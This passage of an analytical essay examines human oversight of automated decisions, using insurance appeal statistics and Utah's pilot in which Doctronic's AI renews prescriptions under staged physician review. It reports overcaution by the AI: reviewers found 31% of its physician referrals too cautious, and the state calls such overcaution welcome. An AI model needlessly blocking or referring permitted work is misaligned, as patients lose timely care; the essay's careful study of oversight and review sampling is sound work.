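Critics object that appeals catch few errors because few people appeal, and data from American health insurance support this objection. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that people with private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refusals of advance approval for treatment in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. People with plans bought through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

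In the Medicare plans, about 96 of every 1,000 refusals ended in a reversal. The share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected depends on how many of the unchallenged refusals were also wrong. If 10% were wrong, appeals corrected about half of the mistakes, and if 50% were wrong, fewer than a fifth. An insurer could estimate the rate by reopening a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Some reversals followed new paperwork and didn't mean that the first decision was careless.

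The objection is mostly right about individual mistakes, and an organisation shouldn't treat a low number of appeals as evidence of accuracy. Appeals can do much more against a systematic error. One Robodebt recipient's court case helped win refunds for hundreds of thousands of people who had never sued, but that took years. An agency could get the same benefit sooner by committing to search for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds.

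People appeal only if they know about a decision and have a reason to dislike it. Asylum applicants can't challenge an AI summary that nobody has told them about. And almost nobody appeals a decision that gives them what they asked for, so appeals are a poor safeguard for a system that approves requests automatically.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing such a system. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to handle requests to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines, such as drugs for high blood pressure or depression. State and federal law would normally prevent this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

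The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. The system asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can approve renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on a list of 192, but it can't prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It sends complicated or doubtful cases to a physician.

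Human review decreases in three stages:

| Stage | Patients covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Patients must be told that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and they can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician. A pharmacist might notice a problem even when the patient is unlikely to object because she received the medicine she wanted.

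The first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah produced fairly encouraging results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious. The state wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results very reasonable.

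Of every 1,000 requests, the AI would approve 720. The first physician would want more information, such as a laboratory result, for about 65 of those, and neither physician would support the renewal for about 22. Most of these renewals might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". It also said that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

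The 97% figure was measured in a way that favored the AI. The second physician apparently saw only the cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not know anything was missing. The state has since started an independent evaluation and, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, tightened the requirements on health records and removed one drug from the list.

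Stage one is also too small to reveal rare harms. If each of the 250 patients makes one request, the AI will approve about 180 renewals. Even if none of those turned out to be a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. A mistake that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would have about a one-in-six chance of appearing in stage one and a 60% chance by the end of stage two.

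The stage-two reviews are therefore very important. The agreement requires a physician to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases. With roughly 720 approvals, finding no serious mistakes in a full review would put the rate of serious mistakes below about 0.4%, while finding none in a 10% sample would only put it below about 4%.

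The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required scores. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and said Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before stage two (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

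The state's answer was reasonable for stage one, when a physician could still stop a bad renewal. It is less useful for deciding when to leave stage one, because officials could interpret "consistent safety" more loosely after months of work on the pilot. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in stage one.

Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists Legion, Nolla and August AI as additional companies.

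Doctronic also hopes to add drugs to its list, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now refers to physicians. That would save patients some unnecessary appointments. But the AI currently flags these additional cases as doubtful, so the 91% and 97% agreement rates are little evidence of how it would perform on them. Physicians would need to review those renewals before they reached a pharmacy, as they did for the first patients.
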